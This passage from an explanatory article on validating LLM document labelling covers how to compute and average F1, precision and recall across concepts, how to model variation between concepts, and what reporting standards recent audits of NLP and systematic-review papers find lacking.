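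The reconstruction also conflicts with the paper's discussion of errors. Lam and colleagues write that LLooM was generally more likely than the annotator to mark a document as positive, especially in borderline cases. For example, LLooM counted a post thanking Pennsylvania Democrats who had organised and knocked on doors as advocacy, and the annotator didn't. But a precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.53 means that LLooM flagged too few posts, and in the reconstructed counts it gives 55 positive labels to the annotator's 89. The remark may describe the five-point answers before the cut-off turned "Agree" into a no, or a few concepts in the other datasets. If it describes the five-point answers, a lower cut-off might have raised F1 considerably on the political posts.

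### Three averages of F1

The mean F1 over LLooM's concepts is 0.59, but the harmonic mean of their mean precision (0.70) and mean recall (0.59) is 0.64. Both numbers are called "macro F1" in the literature. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) calls the first "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages", and proves that the second is never lower than the first and can be up to 0.5 higher.

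In their extreme example, a classifier sorts documents into classes A and B. It gets 100 documents of each class right and wrongly puts another 10,000 B documents into A. Precision is 0.01 and recall is 1 for class A, and the reverse for class B. F1 is 0.02 for both classes, so the averaged F1 is 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, which makes the F1 of averages 0.505. Averaging precision and recall before computing F1 hides that neither class had high values for both.

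The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another of their examples, making a classifier favour one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowered the averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend the averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that use the F1 of averages and notes that this score can't be broken down into contributions from each class. A reader therefore can't trace a low value to particular concepts.

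Their formula for the gap also applies to separate yes-or-no concepts. The gap is zero only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same for every concept. LLooM's gap was 0.05, so the ratio varied, and the LLM was stricter on some concepts than on others.

The micro average is a single F1 computed from the sum of the concepts' confusion matrices. For the four reconstructed political concepts, the averaged F1 is 0.69, the F1 of averages is 0.70 and the micro average is 0.72. The micro average is highest because "Advocacy", the concept with the most positives, also has the best F1.

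Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show how much the method of combining cross-validation results can matter when positives are rare. In cross-validation, researchers split labelled documents into parts, called folds, and test a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. Forman and Scholz used four folds for a task with 15 positives among 1,504 documents. F1 was 73% when calculated from average precision and recall, 69% when averaged across the four folds, and 58% when calculated from the summed counts. One fold had 13 false positives, which count in full in the sum but have less effect on the averages.

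In one simulation study, F1 had almost no bias only when it was computed from counts summed across folds. That result applies to folds because they are repeated samples of one task with a single true F1. Concepts are different tasks with different true scores, and summing their counts gives an F1 that mostly reflects the common concepts. Summed counts are therefore right for combining folds, or several batches of labels for the same concept, but averaging the F1 scores is usually better for summarising different concepts.

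Forman and Scholz also point out that precision is undefined when a classifier flags nothing in a fold, a problem that rare concepts often cause. Software may then count the fold's F1 as zero or skip the fold. In one of their examples, the average F1 was 67% with the zero included and 89% with the fold left out. The same choice arises when an LLM never flags a rare concept, and leaving the concept out of the average rewards the LLM for missing it completely. A paper should say which rule it used.

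McLaren and colleagues average F1 over the answers to each question and then over the questions in a task. The last question of their climate task therefore counts as much as the first, although it applies to only about 45 of the 1,037 sentences.

### Real differences and chance

In the LLooM results, the standard deviations for precision are 0.27 and 0.25 on two datasets and 0.05 on the NeurIPS statements, but a standard deviation from four values is very uncertain. If the true values follow a bell curve, an observed 0.27 is compatible with a true spread from 0.15 to 1.0. Precision lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed about 0.5, and the data set no useful upper limit on the spread.

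Lam and colleagues write that performance varies widely both between datasets and between concepts within a dataset. For F1, their table supports only the second claim. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of F1 across concepts is about 0.14. Even if the datasets didn't differ, averages of four concepts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.14 / √4 = 0.07, which is also the standard deviation of the four dataset averages (0.55, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.53). The evidence that datasets differ is slightly better for precision, which is 0.95 on the political posts and well below that on the other three datasets, although a standard test falls just short of significance.

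Part of the spread between concepts is also chance, because each concept's score comes from a small sample. In the reconstructed political posts, the four recalls (0.70, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.33) have a variance of 0.025. Sampling alone would give each recall a variance of recall × (1 − recall) / positives, which averages 0.011 over the four concepts. Subtracting this leaves 0.014, so the standard deviation of the true recalls is about 0.12, compared with the observed 0.16. Even this remaining spread could be chance, since a test of whether all four recalls are equal gives a p-value of about 0.12.

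A multilevel model does this subtraction more carefully. It has two parts:

true positives for concept j ~ Binomial(positives for concept j, recall of concept j)

log-odds of recall for concept j = μ + u_j, where u_j ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The first line describes chance variation in the sample. The second describes real differences between concepts. Each concept has its own recall, and τ measures how far these recalls spread around the typical value μ. Working with log-odds keeps every recall between 0 and 1. To cover several datasets, the researcher adds a term to the second line for each concept's dataset.

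The model also gives a better estimate for each concept by pulling uncertain scores towards the mean. On the plain recall scale, the weight on a concept's own result is roughly the real variance between concepts divided by the sum of that variance and the concept's sampling variance. For "Social Justice Focus", this is 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.015), or about a half, which moves its estimated recall from 0.33 to about 0.45, towards the mean of 0.55. This adjustment is sensible if the concept resembles the others, but it would overstate the recall of an LLM that fails on that concept, so a paper should print the raw counts next to the adjusted estimate.

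### Predicting the score for a new concept

A researcher who reads an evaluation usually plans to use the LLM on a concept that wasn't in it. The confidence interval for mean performance is too narrow for this purpose because it covers only uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval also accounts for how much performance varies between concepts.

Suppose the mean recall over 16 concepts is 0.59, as in the LLooM evaluation. If the true recalls have a standard deviation of 0.15 between concepts and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.13, the observed recalls have a standard deviation of about 0.20.

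| Number of concepts | 95% interval for the mean recall | 95% prediction interval for a new concept |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| 160 | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

Testing ten times as many concepts makes the interval for the mean much narrower but barely changes the prediction interval, because the classifier's performance differs between concepts. Labelling more documents per concept wouldn't help much either, since with 16 concepts and no sampling noise the prediction interval would still run from about 0.26 to 0.92. The only way to learn much more about how well the classifier works on a new concept is to label documents for that concept. A prediction interval also assumes that the new concept resembles the tested ones, which is doubtful if the evaluation covered topics and the researcher wants to find sarcasm.

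Predicting F1 requires both recall and the false alarm rate. Medical researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test often use a bivariate model, which estimates the typical sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate), the spread of each, and the correlation between them. The same model can be used for a text classifier, with concepts in place of studies. Specificity is a better choice than precision here because precision also depends on prevalence.

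The correlation can matter as much as the spread. Suppose a typical concept has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log-odds scale. A shift of one standard deviation takes recall to 0.64 or 0.90 and specificity to 0.895 or 0.977. At a prevalence of 5%, F1 is 0.58 for the typical concept. If the LLM is strict on some concepts and lenient on others, high recall goes with low specificity:

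| Concept | Recall | Specificity | F1 at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict labelling | 0.64 | 0.977 | 0.62 |
| Lenient labelling | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.46 |
| Easy concept | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.77 |
| Hard concept | 0.64 | 0.895 | 0.35 |

If some concepts are easier than others, recall and specificity rise and fall together, and the last two rows apply. The means and standard deviations are the same as when recall and specificity move in opposite directions, but F1 ranges from 0.35 to 0.77 instead of from 0.46 to 0.62. A different cut-off for each concept could fix much of the variation when the two move in opposite directions. When they move together, the hard concepts need a clearer codebook entry, a better LLM or human coders.

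Fitting such a model requires the four counts for each concept, preferably for dozens of concepts. With only four datasets, any estimate of the spread between datasets would be very uncertain. Readers can't fit one to the published LLooM results, but they could have tried if the paper had included 16 rows of four counts.

### A results table

The table below shows what a paper could report for one dataset. The numbers are invented, except for the advocacy row, which repeats the earlier example. An LLM and a human coder labelled the same random sample of 1,000 forum posts for four concepts. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, and the last column is the F1 from answering yes for every post.

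| Concept | Prevalence | TP / FP / FN / TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of "always yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a party | 30% | 270 / 40 / 30 / 660 | 0.87 (0.83–0.90) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.89 (0.86–0.91) | 0.46 |
| Criticises an opponent | 12% | 78 / 22 / 42 / 858 | 0.78 (0.69–0.85) | 0.65 (0.56–0.73) | 0.71 (0.64–0.77) | 0.21 |
| Advocates for a cause | 5% | 40 / 48 / 10 / 902 | 0.45 (0.35–0.56) | 0.80 (0.67–0.89) | 0.58 (0.48–0.67) | 0.10 |
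| Calls for violence | 0.8% | 5 / 15 / 3 / 977 | 0.25 (0.11–0.47) | 0.63 (0.31–0.86) | 0.36 (0.18–0.59) | 0.02 |

The table doesn't include accuracy, but readers can calculate it from the counts. They can also calculate kappa, balanced accuracy, or an F-score with a different weight, whichever they prefer.

The rows also show what to do about each concept. For advocacy, most errors are false alarms, so somebody can read the 88 flagged posts and discard the wrong ones. For criticism, most errors are misses, so reading the flagged posts wouldn't help much and the prompt may need to be more lenient. For calls for violence, the intervals are so wide that the first step is to find and label more positives.

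A summary for the whole dataset can go under the concept rows. The second column below shows a hypothetical news archive where every concept is a quarter as common but the LLM has the same recall and specificity for each concept.

| Summary over the four concepts | Forum posts | News archive |
|---|---|---|
| Range of prevalence | 0.8% to 30% | 0.2% to 7.5% |
| Mean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mean recall | 0.74 | 0.74 |
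| Mean specificity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Averaged F1 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Range of F1 | 0.36 to 0.89 | 0.14 to 0.69 |
| Micro-averaged F1 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Rarity accounts for the whole difference in averaged F1 between news and forum posts, as recall and specificity in the table show. The averaged F1 alone would suggest that the LLM labels news much worse than forum posts. The micro average is much higher than the averaged F1 because 69% of the true positives are mentions of parties, so researchers who want to know how the LLM handles rare concepts should ignore the micro average.

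When there are only a few concepts, the range is more informative than a standard deviation because it shows the worst case. Pangakis and Wolken found F1 scores from 0.26 to 0.81 on a single set of speeches, and an average would not have shown the lowest one. With dozens of concepts, a plot of each concept's precision against its recall works well, as long as the counts are in an appendix.

Some details apply to the whole dataset and belong in a note:

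- how the researchers chose the validation sample, and the selection probabilities if it wasn't random
- who assigned the reference labels, and how often two coders agreed on the positives for each concept
- the exact version of the LLM, the prompt, and the cut-off for a yes
- which documents the researchers used to revise the prompt or choose the cut-off
- what they did with concepts for which precision or recall was undefined

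If the sample was stratified by the LLM's label, a paper needs to report the counts separately for flagged and unflagged documents, along with the number of documents in each group, so that readers can weight them. The LLooM paper describes its sampling but doesn't specify whether the scores are weighted, which is another reason the reconstruction above is uncertain.

### What papers report

Researchers have long favoured overall accuracy. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) cites a review of studies comparing classifiers in which about 97% of the published results were error rates (one minus accuracy).

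More recent practice varies a great deal. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, in which researchers search for, select and summarise all the studies on a question. Among papers from 2023 to mid-2025, 9.3% of those that used LLMs reported no evaluation, as did 38.0% of those that used software products. For LLM papers, the rate fell from 13.4% for projects with simple prompts, which look most like ordinary document labelling, to 1.7% for those with more engineered prompts. Some of the papers that reported no evaluation may have relied on one published elsewhere.

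Zabaleta and Lin also collected precision and recall from papers that gave both. The 13 LLM papers on selecting studies had a median precision of 0.70 and a median recall of 0.88. The middle half of the papers ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on precision and from 0.78 to 0.97 on recall. Differences in prevalence could explain the wider range for precision, but so could differences in cut-offs and topics. Zabaleta and Lin describe the figures as an inventory of the evidence, not a controlled comparison. If the papers had published their confusion matrices, a bivariate model could have estimated how much the LLMs' own error rates varied.

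A second audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers the human labels in 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing published from 2018 to 2025. Papers gave the number of labelled items for 86.0% of tasks and the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released the annotation guidelines for 34.1%. Of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 onwards, 1,103 (58%) came without any measure of agreement between annotators. Agreement didn't apply to some of those tasks because they had only one annotator, but readers need to know that too.

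Papers released guidelines for 20.1% of tasks before 2022 and 39.8% afterwards, but the share of tasks for which they stated the number of annotators per item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. Papers that used human judgments to evaluate a model gave fewer details than papers that built a dataset. An LLM validation study resembles the model-evaluation papers, because its conclusions depend on the human labels.

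Zabaleta and Lin propose a 16-item checklist for reviews that use LLMs. It is not yet an official extension of PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews. It covers most of the notes listed above, including the model version, prompts, cut-offs, reference standards and the share of outputs that people checked. It also covers performance on each task, false positives and false negatives. The checklist doesn't cover prevalence, confidence intervals or baselines, so a paper could satisfy it and still publish a precision that readers can't interpret. The item on sharing materials includes the validation sample and its labels, where the law and ethics allow, and readers could calculate the missing figures from those.

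Kunilovskaya and colleagues ask researchers to report details of every annotation task, including the number of annotators, how many labelled each item, their training, and their access to the guidelines. They recommend similar standards for LLM annotators, covering the exact model version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings, and the validation procedure. Their recommendations also concern the annotation process more than the scores.

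Both audits relied on LLMs to read the papers, so their figures depend on the same kind of validation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro against 72 tasks that people had coded, and it reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.59 between two people. The average covers many attributes, some of them extremely rare. None of the 72 tasks reported the annotators' political orientation, so agreement on that attribute was perfect, but the LLM's recall could not be measured. The LLM found 15 tasks that did report it among the 2,667 in the full collection, and it is unknown how many it missed.
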